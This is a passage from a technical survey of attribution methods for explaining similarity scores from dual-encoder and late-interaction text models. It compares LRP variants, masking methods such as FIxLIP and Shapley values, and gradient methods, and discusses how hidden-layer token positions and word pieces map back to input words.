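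They also compared AttnLRP with the constant-weight rule on BERT classifiers of film reviews. Attributions computed with constant weights matched the effect of removing single words more closely, although AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests. The advantage of constant weights came mainly from the middle and late layers, and AttnLRP's rules could be more useful in the early ones. They suggest that the softmax step fails when attention is nearly flat, because the slopes are then a poor guide to the effect of removing a word. This gives some support to Vasileiou and Eberle's choice, since they also used BERT-type encoders. It suggests that AttnLRP's way of crediting the queries and keys may add more error than it removes, but doesn't show that they are unimportant.

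Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, use the same softmax step in a method for text generators and accept that it breaks conservation. They scored methods by how much of the model's confidence remained when they kept only the top-ranked tokens, minus how much remained when they removed those tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B, their method scored 30 on film reviews, compared with 12 for the next best. On questions about a paragraph, it scored 74.8, slightly more than the 72.4 for averaged attention weights. Their method differs from the others in several ways, so these results don't show how much tracing relevance through the queries and keys helps.

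### AttnLRP and DynamicLRP on dual encoders

The papers that introduced AttnLRP and DynamicLRP don't apply them to similarity scores. Achtibat and colleagues evaluated AttnLRP on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers.

DynamicLRP mainly solves a software problem. Earlier LRP programs need new code for each architecture, while DynamicLRP can assemble a backward pass for most networks from rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. The absolute-value split at skip connections is difficult because it needs the two numbers that were added. Software for derivatives doesn't store them, since the derivative is one whatever they were, so DynamicLRP postpones the split until it has recovered them from operations further down. Lee and Millan Arias counted 31,465 operations in 15 models, and DynamicLRP's rules covered all but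 25. One of the models was SigLIP-2, which matches images with captions, but they didn't explain any of its scores.

Their tests on text used question-answering models. In RoBERTa-large, the token with the highest attribution lay within the model's predicted answer 97.5% of the time. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the model marks where the answer starts and ends, and an attribution that just returned those positions would get a perfect result. In their comparison with AttnLRP on a vision transformer, they skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the values, so the two programs' equal scores are not evidence about the softmax rule.

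Either program could supply the separate passes that BiLRP combines. Eberle and colleagues note that the combination step also works with other attribution methods, though the result is no longer a Taylor decomposition of the score. With AttnLRP, the relevance lost in the softmax would affect both texts. If 30% of every embedding entry were lost for each text, the pair matrix would sum to 49% of the score, and the loss would probably vary from one pair to the next.

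## Attribution by masking words and fitting a simpler model

Masking methods remove words, record how the score changes and turn the changes into attributions. They only need to run the encoder, whereas DecompX, integrated Jacobians and BiLRP need access to its layers or derivatives. Masking therefore also works on embedding models offered only as an online service. It needs no rules for skip connections or the softmax, but the results depend on which words are removed together and what is put in their place.

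### One word at a time, with the other text fixed

The simplest masking method is leave-one-out. Write $a\setminus i$ for text $a$ without token $i$. The attribution to $i$ is the fall in the score when we remove it:

$$f(a,b)-f(a\setminus i,b)=\big(g(a)-g(a\setminus i)\big)^{\top}h(b).$$

In a dual encoder, $h(b)$ does not depend on $a$. We can compute it once and treat the score as a function of $a$ alone, so every method for single-input models applies. *Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection* (Lozano, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) uses this to find the words that make two sentences differ in meaning. It runs two standard programs, SHAP and LIME, on a function that returns the dissimilarity of two embeddings. SHAP then returns a value for each token of the second sentence only.

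Leave-one-out measures what the encoder does without the word, including any change in attention weights or normalisation. But removing words from only one text doesn't show which words in the other text the encoder had matched them with. In the earlier example of the two encoders, removing "doctor" lowers the score by 0.4 whether the encoder had matched it with "physician" or with "vehicle".

We can remove a token by deleting it, which moves the later tokens forward, or by replacing it with a mask or "unknown" token. We can also leave it in place and block the other positions from attending to it. These methods can give different scores, so an attribution by masking depends on the removal method.

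### Removing several words: LIME and Shapley values

Leave-one-out gives zero to words that duplicate each other, like the two mentions of coffee in the earlier example. To find such words, a method has to remove several at once.

Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME in 2016. As *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages* (2018) describes it, LIME represents a text as a list of words that are present or absent, samples versions with some words missing, and scores each version. It then fits a simple model to the scores, usually a linear one, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its attribution. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that LIME's explanations of image classifiers overlapped substantially with integrated gradients summed over regions of the image. If the same is true for text, agreement between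 LIME and integrated gradients is weak confirmation of either.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the tokens in $S$ remain, and let $N$ be the set of all $n$ tokens. The value of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value of token $i$ is the average change in $v$ from adding that token, over all orders of adding the tokens to an empty text. These values sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, so they are complete.

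The unit that receives +1 from "good" and −3 from "not" shows how the methods differ. It outputs 1 if only "good" is present and 0 in the other three cases.

| Method | good | not | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, straight path | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Both masking methods show that "not" cancelled "good". Leave-one-out gives "good" an attribution of zero because removing it from a text that still contains "not" doesn't change the model's output.

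Computing exact Shapley values requires scoring every subset of tokens, or 1,048,576 masked versions of a 20-token sentence. Programs therefore sample subsets, and the result depends on the sample. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) warns that sampled Shapley values for text classifiers are highly sensitive to the random seed. An easy check is to run the program twice with different seeds and compare the attributions.

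### The double difference

To get an attribution for a pair of tokens, we can remove one token from each text, separately and together:

$$D_{ij}=f(a,b)-f(a\setminus i,b)-f(a,b\setminus j)+f(a\setminus i,b\setminus j).$$

Suppose two texts that both contain "coffee" score 0.80. Removing the word from only the first text lowers the score to 0.60, removing it from only the second lowers it to 0.55, and removing it from both lowers it to 0.50. Then $D=0.80-0.60-0.55+0.50=0.15$. Removing "coffee" from the first text lowers the score by 0.20 if the second text still contains the word, but by only 0.05 if it doesn't. The difference of 0.15 is the part of the score that depends on the word being in both texts.

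If we replace each $f$ with a dot product and multiply out, we get

$$D_{ij}=\big(g(a)-g(a\setminus i)\big)^{\top}\big(h(b)-h(b\setminus j)\big).$$

The attribution to a pair of tokens, one from each text, is exactly the dot product of the changes in embeddings caused by masking each token. This also holds for cosine similarity if each encoder's output is already normalized to unit length. We therefore don't need to run the encoders separately for each pair of masked texts. For two 20-token sentences, we encode the two originals and 40 masked versions, then compute all 400 pairwise attributions by matrix multiplication. A cross-encoder would need 441 runs on joined texts.

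The formula has the same form as DecompX, integrated Jacobians and BiLRP, with one vector per token and a dot product for each pair. But here the vectors are measured changes in the embedding, and they generally don't sum to any particular quantity. If the encoder added a fixed vector for each token, $D_{ij}$ would equal $p_i^{\top}q_j$, the exact split. In a real encoder, duplicated words get too little credit and words that matter only in combination get too much. If we replace both texts entirely instead of removing single tokens, the double difference becomes $\Delta$, the quantity that integrated Jacobians divide up.

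### FIxLIP: random masks and a fitted model

Random masks can also handle duplicated words in pairs of texts. Joukovsky and colleagues (2023) extended LIME to two inputs by fitting a bilinear model, in which every pair of tokens has a weight that counts only when both tokens are present. Moeller and colleagues reimplemented this method for captions and images, and found that the fit was sensitive to its settings and needed extensive tuning to converge.

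Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, propose a method with a firmer basis, FIxLIP. They wrote it for an image and a caption, but the steps for two texts would be the same:

1. Choose a keep probability $p$, and draw masks for each text separately by keeping every token with probability $p$, independently of the others.
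2. Run each encoder on its own masked texts and store the embeddings.
3. Compare every masked version of the first text with every masked version of the second. With 1,000 masks per text, 2,000 encoder runs give a million scores.
4. Fit a model that predicts the score from the tokens that remain.

If $M$ is the set of tokens that remain in both texts, the fitted model is

$$\hat v(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}.$$

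The simpler model has a constant, a term for each token and a term for each pair. The fit minimises the weighted squared error over all masks. A mask that keeps $|M|$ of the $n$ tokens in the two texts has weight $p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}$. Keeping each token independently with probability $p$ samples masks in proportion to these weights, so ordinary least squares on the sampled scores is enough. One could also draw masks uniformly and apply the weights in the fit.

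The pair terms are called weighted Banzhaf interactions, after another way of dividing a payoff in game theory. Each one is the double difference for that pair, averaged over random masks of all the other tokens. Because the masks for the two texts are independent, the average for a pair that crosses the texts also splits into a dot product:

$$e_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[g(S\cup i)-g(S)\big]^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(T\cup j)-h(T)\big],$$

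where $S$ and $T$ are random subsets of the remaining tokens of each text. So with unlimited samples, FIxLIP's cross-text terms also come from one vector per token, namely the average change in the embedding when we add that token. One could estimate these vectors for each text on its own and skip the joint fit, if only the cross-text terms were of interest.

The joint fit also includes pairs within one text, which an ordinary pair matrix leaves out. For the unit in the table above, it gives "good" +1, "not" 0 and the pair −1, which describes the unit exactly. But the fit can't represent an effect that needs three words. When "not" changes how well "good" matches "bad" in the other text, the fit spreads that effect over the three pairs and the single tokens. Baniecki and colleagues list the restriction to pairs as a limitation, and found a photograph of a town sign where three tokens seemed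 to act together.

Comparing all combinations takes little compute, but a million scores from 2,000 masked texts contain less information than a million independent ones. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimated fitting error remains unbiased. Their bound on its variance implies that 1,000 masks per text give an estimate at least as precise as 500 independent pairs of masks would, and possibly far more precise. However many combinations are compared, the fit needs at least 211 different masks of a 20-token text, because it has 20 token terms, 190 internal pair terms and a constant for that text.

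They chose Banzhaf over Shapley interactions partly for speed. Banzhaf weights split into independent distributions for the two sides, and nobody knows whether Shapley weights do. Sampling each side separately made the model runs about 20 times faster and the whole program about five times faster. However, Banzhaf interactions don't guarantee completeness, meaning that the fitted model may not reproduce the score of the two unmasked texts, so it is worth comparing $\hat v$ for the full texts with the real score.

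### What the keep probability changes

With $p=0.5$, half the words are missing on average. "The coffee was not good" survives whole in only one mask out of 32, and the encoder mostly receives fragments such as "the was good". At $p=0.7$ the sentence keeps 3.5 words on average, and at $p=0.3$ it keeps 1.5. If the encoder was trained on complete sentences, its embedding of a fragment may have little to do with how it treats normal text. A simpler model could therefore fit the scores for these fragments accurately but misrepresent how the encoder treats complete sentences.

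The value of $p$ affects the attributions even when fragments cause no problems. FIxLIP can reduce its terms to one value per token by adding $p$ times the token's pair terms to its own term. In the example, "good" gets $1-p$ and "not" gets $-p$. As $p$ approaches 1, these values approach the leave-one-out values of 0 and −1. At $p=0.5$, they equal the Shapley values. This equality always holds for two tokens but need not hold for more.

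A very high $p$ brings back the weaknesses of leave-one-out. If either of two mentions of coffee is enough for a match, each mention gets a share of $1-p$, so at $p=0.9$ both look unimportant. The estimates also become noisier, because only 1% of the masks remove both tokens of a given pair, compared with 25% at $p=0.5$.

Baniecki and colleagues tried $p$ values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and each predicted scores best for texts and images with about that share of tokens left. The fit at 0.7 also predicted scores for inputs with few tokens left much better than the fit at 0.3 predicted scores for inputs with more tokens left, which they take as a reason to raise $p$. That seems right for someone who wants to explain the score of a complete text. But no single value is correct, and a conclusion that holds at 0.5 but not at 0.7 probably describes how the model scores fragments.

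Masking can also break words apart. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała et al., 2026) applies FIxLIP to medical images and captions. In its example, a tokenizer can split "saddle embolus" (a blood clot) into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us", so a mask that keeps "sad" and hides "dle" produces a different word. The paper therefore masks whole words or phrases together, which also leaves fewer terms to fit. On short captions, grouping by grammatical phrase raised the average gap between insertion and deletion curves from 0.73 to 0.79, a small gain given standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.41.

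On long captions, separate tokens did slightly better than grouped ones. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that separate tokens reflect the model's scattered attention to background noise and adverbs, which grouping is designed to remove. If the model does respond to adverbs, though, a faithful attribution should show it. Grouping "not good" is sensible because the words work together, but it can also hide behaviour that a user would want to know about.

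Lozano and colleagues avoid fragments differently. To compare "the bird flies fast over the hill" with "the car rides fast over the hill", they copy runs of words from the first sentence into the second and measure how much the similarity rises. Replacing "the car rides" with "the bird flies", for example, makes the sentences identical. The inserted text is always real language, though many insertions produce odd sentences. This method did better than SHAP and LIME at finding the spans that human annotators had marked as different, but Lozano and colleagues acknowledge that their results can only be as good as the encoder's sensitivity to differences in meaning.

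### From captions to a second text

All the FIxLIP experiments used encoders that match images with text, mainly CLIP and SigLIP-2. The main tests used 1,000 photographs and captions that the CLIP models had scored as most similar. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about pairs of sentences, and little about pairs with low scores.

The algebra carries over because it requires only two separate encoders and a dot product. The method for masking captions also carries over. Baniecki and colleagues block attention to the masked tokens and never mask the start and end markers. They checked that the score of an empty input stayed about the same for captions of different lengths.

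The value of that empty score doesn't carry over. When one encoder processes both texts, two empty texts have a cosine close to 1, which is the extra 1 that appeared with integrated Jacobians. This can distort the pair terms. For example, if two unrelated one-word texts have a cosine of 0 with each other and with the empty text, their double difference is $0-0-0+1=1$, the highest score one would expect for a perfect match.

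Longer texts and a higher $p$ reduce the problem. For "The coffee was not good" and "Bad coffee", both texts are empty in about 8% of combinations at $p=0.3$ but in only 0.02% at $p=0.7$. The projection suggested earlier for padding would correct the one-word example if applied to the empty text's embedding, but its effect on ordinary sentences is just as uncertain.

### Gradient methods that explain one text at a time

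Holding one text fixed also makes gradient methods simpler, since the output is then a single number instead of an embedding. Yüksel (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers*, applies integrated gradients to search models this way. The method keeps the document fixed, replaces the query with padding tokens, and follows the path back to the real query. It then does the same for the document, keeping the query fixed.

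The result is two lists of token values instead of a matrix. The query's values add up to $f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)$ and the document's to $f(a,b)-f(a,r_b)$. If replacing either text with padding gives a score near zero, each list accounts for roughly the whole score, so adding the lists would count the score twice. The lists also differ slightly from the row and column sums of integrated Jacobians. A query token's value here is $g_{\leftarrow i}^{\top}h(b)$, while its row sum is $g_{\leftarrow i}^{\top}(h(b)-h(r_b))$.

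Yüksel compared a DistilBERT retriever before and after further training on queries generated for a new subject area. On biomedical papers, the total attribution to titles was strongly negative for the original model and positive for the retrained one. This is plausible, because only the retraining data put a title at the start of each document. Some other results are odd, such as the original model's attributions for a question about investing in gold, which were positive for "french" and negative for "financial" when summed over the top 25 documents. Yüksel notes that the analysis is qualitative and covers a small sample of queries, so one can't tell whether these attributions reflect the model's behavior or an error in the method. Deleting "french" from those documents and encoding them again would help distinguish the two.

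Grad-ECLIP is faster because it needs no path. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, start from the fact that CLIP's text encoder takes its embedding from the end-of-text position. In a given layer, attention builds an output $o$ for that position by summing the value vectors $v_i$ of the tokens. Grad-ECLIP computes the derivative of the similarity with respect to $o$ and scores each token by

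$$H_i=\max\Big(0,\ \lambda_i\sum_c \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_c}\,v_{ic}\Big),$$

where $c$ runs over the entries of the vectors. For text, Zhao and colleagues add up the scores from the last eight layers.

The weight $\lambda_i$ ought to be the attention weight, but Zhao and colleagues found attention weights too concentrated on a few tokens to give useful maps. They instead rescale the raw match between query and key to lie between 0 and 1. Both this rescaling and their use of one attention head instead of several depart from what the encoder computed. The formula also sets every negative value to zero, so it can't show that a word lowered the similarity. The scores don't sum to any meaningful quantity.

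In tests that removed words from captions and measured retrieval, Grad-ECLIP still did better than the three other transformer methods and raw attention. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring words first, the average success rate in finding the right image was 0.100, compared with 0.108 for the next best method (lower is better). The rate was 0.112 either without the weights $\lambda_i$ or with only the last layer, so the advantage depended on both choices. Their table comparing numbers of layers uses the same dataset as the main test, which makes the small lead less convincing.

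The Grad-ECLIP paper left masking methods out of its numerical comparisons partly because they take more computation. RISE, a masking method, took 6.2 seconds per image, while Grad-ECLIP took 0.017. Computation is much less of a problem for captions, since leave-one-out needs only one extra run per word. For transformers more generally, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports that masking-based Shapley methods scored consistently well and gradient methods scored lower.

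### How often the encoder has to run

The table shows the number of passes through either encoder for two 20-token sentences and embeddings of 768 numbers. The number for FIxLIP is based on the main budget of Baniecki and colleagues, $2^{21}$ scores, divided equally between the texts.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Pair matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 2 | 2 | no |
| Double difference | 42 | 0 | yes |
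| Integrated gradients, 50 steps, each text in turn | 102 | 100 | no |
| BiLRP | 2 | 1,536 | yes |
| FIxLIP | about 2,900 | 0 | yes |
| Integrated Jacobians, 50 steps | 100 | 76,800 | yes |
| Exact Shapley values, each text in turn | about 2.1 million | 0 | no |

These figures don't measure running time, which also depends on how long each pass takes. A backward pass usually takes longer than a forward pass, but Grad-ECLIP's backward passes stop partway through the model, as do those of integrated Jacobians when they attribute to a deep layer. Memory can also be a limit. Moeller and colleagues' derivative-based program ran out of memory when Baniecki and colleagues tried it on a larger CLIP model with captions of more than 24 tokens.

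The methods' compute also grows at different rates with text length. The double difference needs one more run for every additional token, so two 300-token passages take 602 runs. BiLRP still takes 1,536 backward passes, but each is longer. Exact Shapley values are infeasible at this length, since every additional token doubles the number of masked versions. Among the methods that produce a pair matrix, FIxLIP's compute grows fastest, because a 300-token passage has 44,850 internal pairs and fitting them all would take more than 45,000 different masks. Baniecki and colleagues handle large inputs by first ranking single tokens and fitting pair terms only among the top 72, or by fitting only the pairs that cross the two inputs. The first shortcut can miss a word like "good" in the table above, which leave-one-out scores at zero although it takes part in the strongest interaction.

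## From hidden-layer positions back to words

The matrix that pairs "not ... good" with "bad" has words as row labels, but its cells refer to ninth-layer vectors. Many published token matrices also stop at a hidden layer. Möller and colleagues argue that hidden positions in a transformer still correspond to input tokens, or to their contexts. The distinction matters because if the vector at "good" mostly reflects its context, a high value in its row doesn't mean that the word "good" produced the match. They list this among the method's limitations in their 2024 paper.

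### Signs at layer 11 and at the output

The choice of layer affects the signs of the cells. In the MPNet encoder, 38% of the attributions to layer 11 were negative, while 95% of those to the output representation were positive. Two RoBERTa-type encoders also had mostly positive cells at the output, and the larger one had mostly positive cells in its last few layers too.

Average pooling probably explains much of this. An average has the same derivative at every step of the path, so for final vectors $u_i$ and $v_j$ of texts with $n$ and $m$ tokens, the output-layer cell is simply

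$$A_{ij}=\frac{1}{nm}\,(u_i-r_i)^{\top}(v_j-r'_j),$$

where $r_i$ and $r'_j$ are the vectors that padding produces at the same positions. This is the shortcut of multiplying last-layer vectors, with the padding subtracted. And last-layer vectors can be very similar to one another: *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* notes that the cosine between randomly chosen token vectors tends to be close to 1 in models like BERT.

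Suppose that, after the subtraction, the first text has the vectors $(1,0.3)$ and $(1,-0.3)$ and the second has $(0.8,0.3)$ and $(0.8,-0.3)$. The four dot products are 0.89, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.89. All are positive because the first entry, which is the same at every position in a text, contributes more than the second. If the word "poorly" had earlier reduced this shared entry from 1 to 0.8, it would have lowered all four products, but its own row would still be positive. So the output-layer matrix in which "poorly" doesn't lower the score isn't evidence that the encoder ignored the word. Layer 11 is followed by one more layer of mixing, so its matrix can still show some of the opposition between positions.

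### How much of a hidden vector comes from its own word

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how input tokens mix in the hidden vectors of BERT-base, using 408 examples with an average of 58 tokens. They differentiated each hidden vector with respect to every input token. A token's share of a hidden vector is the size of its derivative divided by the sum of the sizes for all input tokens.

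| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has the largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

If all 58 tokens contributed equally to a word's final vector, each would account for 1.7% of it. The word itself contributes about six times that much, but almost nine tenths of the vector still comes from the other tokens.

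The same paper reports that the words remain easy to identify. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from hidden vectors back to input vectors, then looked for the nearest input token in the same sentence. In the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time. Without the trained map, the lookup worked well up to about layer 4 and then steadily worsened. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) also looked up nearest tokens directly, and found that from layer 8 onwards the vectors can't be interpreted as their input tokens. The two results are consistent if the later layers keep a word's identity but encode it differently.

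The shares seem to conflict with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that other positions supply only about a fifth of an attention block's output, partly because the two papers add up contributions differently. For example, a position's own token might contribute a vector of length 25, while 57 other tokens each contribute a vector of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Brunner and colleagues add the lengths, which gives the own token $25/82$, or 30%. Kobayashi and colleagues add the context vectors first, and their sum has a length of only $\sqrt{57}\approx 7.5$, so the own token gets $25/32.5$, or 77%. This may not explain the whole difference, because the measures differ in other ways too. For instance, the derivatives also cover the feed-forward blocks and changes in attention weights.

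The 93% is the more misleading figure for someone reading a matrix, because a word can be identifiable at a position without contributing to the score. Suppose the hidden vector at "good" is $(0.2,1)$, where the first entry identifies the word and the second came from "not". If the other text's embedding is $(0,-1)$, the row for "good" gets −1, all of it from "not". A map that uses the first entry would still correctly identify the word as "good" every time.

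A row labelled "good" in a layer-9 matrix is best read as whatever the encoder has stored at that position. Often this will be the word together with its phrase, since Brunner and colleagues found that a token's nearest neighbours contributed most of its context at every depth, except at the opening marker. However, they studied BERT without any training as an embedding model, and such training could spread information more widely. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compared three ways of representing a sentence: the average of its token vectors, the vector of the special marker, and the vector of a randomly chosen token. The three representations gave very similar results on many tasks, even where their cosines made them look unrelated. If a random position can stand in for the whole sentence, readers can infer little from its label about what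 a match there is based on.

This affects conclusions about single words. Möller and colleagues found that "not" usually receives small attributions, and took this as further evidence that sentence encoders mostly ignore negation. They may well be right about the encoders, but a hidden-layer matrix would also show small attributions for "not" if earlier layers had already moved its effect into the vector of the adjective it negates.

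Attributing a match to words requires starting the integration path at the input or decomposing the hidden vectors all the way back to it. Multiplying a layer-9 matrix by Brunner and colleagues' shares would not be enough, because a share describes the whole hidden vector, and the part that matched the other text may come from a different word than the rest.

### Late interaction: an exact sum of contextual matches

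Some search models avoid pooling altogether. ColBERT, which Khattab and Zaharia introduced in 2020, encodes the query and the document separately but keeps one vector per token. It compares them only at the end, which is why such models are called late-interaction models. With all vectors scaled to length one, the score is

$$s(q,d)=\sum_i \max_j\; u_i^{\top}v_j,$$

so each query token adds its best match among the document's tokens.

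This score is the exact sum of a pair matrix with one filled cell per row, and computing the matrix requires no reference input or propagation rule. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) points out that the plain sum weights every query token equally, and trains 129 parameters to weight them by how informative they are. *COIL* (2021) describes a stricter design that compares a query token only with occurrences of the same token in the document, but its vectors are still contextual. The value for "bank" in the query and "bank" in the document depends on whether the words around them concern rivers or loans. The matrix doesn't show the influence of those surrounding words separately, so its attribution is exact for positions but not for words.

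In *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT*, Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2020) show how much a position's content can differ from its token label. They examined 400 queries with a slightly simplified ColBERT. In the query "the symptoms of shingles", the token "of" mostly matched "shingles" in the documents. In "when did family feud come out?", "come" matched a word that wasn't in the query, such as "released" or "july", 97% of the time. In both cases the matrix would show a common word contributing to the score, although the content of the match came at least partly from neighbouring words.

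Formal and colleagues also measured each word's importance by leaving its terms out of the sum and comparing the new ranking of documents with the old one. A value of 1 means that the ranking stayed the same. Leaving out "shingles" gave 0.88 and leaving out "symptoms" gave 0.87, although one would expect the name of the disease to matter most. They suggest several possible reasons, including that most of the candidate documents may contain the word anyway, since a keyword search had selected them, and that another query token may have the same content, as "of" does here. In the second case, the test understates the word's importance, because "of" still contributes content from "shingles" after the terms for "shingles" are left out of the sum. Deleting "shingles" before encoding would remove both contributions.

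The labels are more reliable for rare words. Formal and colleagues compared each term's vectors across documents and found that a rare term's vectors pointed in nearly the same direction everywhere, while a common term's vectors varied with the surrounding text. The correlation between rarity and consistency of direction was 0.77, and training for search strengthened this pattern. A cell that links two occurrences of "hypertrophy" is therefore probably about that word, while a cell for "of" could reflect almost any of the words nearby.

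Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models* that the scores of ColBERT and COIL depend heavily on words that the query and document share and on the important words in the document. Some of their methods for dropping the other document vectors saved storage without substantially harming the search results. The dropped words can still matter, because the encoder has already read them and they can affect the vectors that remain.

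Edy, Conti and Macé (2026), in *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics*, show how adding words to the end of a document affects its score. In a left-to-right encoder, the added words leave all earlier vectors unchanged, so each query token's best match can only stay the same or improve. This favours long documents whether or not they are relevant. In an encoder that reads in both directions, the added words change every vector, so the score can fall even if no query token matches any of them, and no cell in the pair matrix represents this effect.

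One study tested four embedding models on 649 queries and 56,718 passages, measuring how much adding a passage of a given length worsened the ranking. With the left-to-right late-interaction model, longer passages worsened it more at almost every length. The two bidirectional late-interaction models had this problem only at extreme lengths, and a left-to-right model with a single embedding per text didn't have it at all. The left-to-right models were also much larger (4 billion parameters against 0.15 billion), so the comparison between reading directions isn't perfectly controlled.

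The maximum in the formula adds another difficulty. If a document mentions coffee twice, with matches of 0.81 and 0.80, the matrix credits the first mention with 0.81 and the second with nothing. Yet removing the first mention would lower the score by only about 0.01, ignoring any effect of the changed context. Edy and colleagues examined failed searches to see whether the lower-ranked matches contain useful information. On one dataset, the relevant document had better matches than the top-ranked document beyond the first few, but this pattern did not hold overall. Ignoring the lower-ranked matches therefore seems to do little harm to ranking, but it makes a single cell a poor guide to the effect of deleting a word.

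### Projecting an embedding onto the vocabulary

Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, read an embedding in terms of words without tracing it back to the input. BERT's original training task was to fill in masked words, and for this it has an output layer (the masked-language-modelling head) that turns a vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Ram and colleagues feed it the finished embedding $e$ of a question or passage:

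$$P(t)=\frac{\exp\big(w_t^{\top}\phi(e)\big)}{\sum_{t'}\exp\big(w_{t'}^{\top}\phi(e)\big)},$$

where $w_t$ is the fixed vector of token $t$ and $\phi$ is a small transformation inside the head. There was no guarantee that this would work. Nobody had trained the head on whole-text embeddings, and training for search had changed the encoder but not the head.

The resulting lists are readable. For DPR, a retriever built on BERT, 63% of the words that a question shared with its correct passage were among the top 20 tokens of the question's projection, and 53% were among the top 20 for the passage. Before training for search, the figures were 16% and 8%. Some of the tokens don't occur in the text. The question "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?" produced "justices" and "nine", which is the answer. Almost 14% of the top five tokens for questions were words missing from the question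 but present in the correct passage.

A token attribution could never include "nine", because it can only distribute the score among the input tokens. The projection, however, describes one embedding regardless of the other text, doesn't show which input word led to "nine", and gives probabilities that don't add up to the similarity score. It can still help interpret a pair matrix, for example when "judges" matches a passage that only mentions "justices".

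The projections also leave words out. A passage about Michael Jack had his name in its title, but "michael" ranked low in the passage's projection, and DPR failed to retrieve the passage for a question about where he was born. Ram and colleagues call this token amnesia. To see how common it is, they took questions for which BM25, a standard keyword method, had found a correct passage, which meant that the question and passage shared words. The lowest-ranked shared word was typically much further down the projection when DPR missed the passage than when DPR found it.

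That is a correlation, but they also tried adding vectors for a text's own words to its embedding, with more weight on rare words. DPR's top 20 passages then contained the answer to 65.4% of simple questions about named entities, up from 49.7%. For S-MPNet, a stronger encoder, the share rose from 57.6% to 68.5%. This suggests that the embeddings lacked usable information about particular words. It doesn't establish that amnesia caused any particular failure, because the remedy adds all of a text's words, not just the forgotten ones.

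A word in the text can have little effect on the embedding, even if it is the word anyone would search for. If that is true of "michael", a faithful attribution method should give it a value near zero. The name's low rank in the projection doesn't prove that it has little effect, because the head is one fixed way of reading the vector. Brunner and colleagues' trained map recovered many tokens that a direct lookup had missed. Comparing the passage's embeddings with and without the name would settle the question.

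### Joining word pieces and dropping special tokens

Even a matrix that does refer to the input is about tokens, and rare words often consist of several. Someone who wants one number per word has to add the pieces or average them, and the choice can reverse the order of two words. Suppose a tokenizer splits "hypertrophy" into three pieces and keeps "left" whole, with these invented attributions:

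| Word | Pieces | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| hypertrophy | 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| left | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Summing ranks "hypertrophy" above "left", but averaging gives "left" almost twice the attribution of "hypertrophy". The effect is stronger for word pairs, because two words of three pieces each share nine cells and averaging divides their total by nine. Averaging therefore lowers the scores of exact matches on long, rare words, which Formal and colleagues found that ColBERT favours.

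In both papers, Möller and colleagues average the scores of a word's pieces before counting which parts of speech and syntactic roles appear among the top attributions. Their counts might therefore understate names and technical terms, though probably not by much on everyday sentences, where most words are single tokens. Formal and colleagues add the scores instead, as ColBERT does, and note that this makes rare words more important because they tend to be longer.

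Summing the token values within each word is the better default because it preserves their total. Its drawback is clearest at the output layer of an encoder with average pooling. If all the cells there are similar, the sums rank words mainly by their number of pieces. This ranking matches how the encoder pools its vectors, but it depends more on the tokenizer than on what the words mean. Averaging shows how strongly a typical piece of a word matched, but the resulting values are not shares of the score.

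In Möller and colleagues' matrices for a large set of question pairs, the cells linking identical special tokens (opening or closing markers) averaged 0.000 and those for common punctuation marks about 0.002, compared with 0.236 for the word "anger". Dropping the marker and punctuation cells makes almost no difference, but these averages don't cover cells that link a marker to an ordinary word. They also don't apply to encoders that keep only the first position, where the opening marker receives the entire score in a last-layer matrix.

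A zero attribution can also result from the choice of reference input. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* ran integrated gradients for comparison, using a reference that replaced every word with a mask token but kept the opening and separator markers. A marker that is the same in the text and the reference doesn't change along the path between them, so it gets exactly zero regardless of how the model uses it.

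In ColBERT, the special tokens can matter much more. *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025) explains that ColBERT pads queries with mask tokens, which lets the model fill in words that the query might have contained. These positions and the opening marker each add a best match to the score. Suppose a query scores 8, of which the mask positions contribute 3. Hiding the mask rows leaves a matrix that adds up to 5, and rescaling it to 8 would wrongly attribute those 3 points to the user's words. Formal and colleagues avoided this problem by training a ColBERT without the padding or the query and document markers. Its ranking score on a standard benchmark fell only from 0.349 to 0.343. However, their matrices explain the simplified model, so explaining the original still requires keeping the extra rows.

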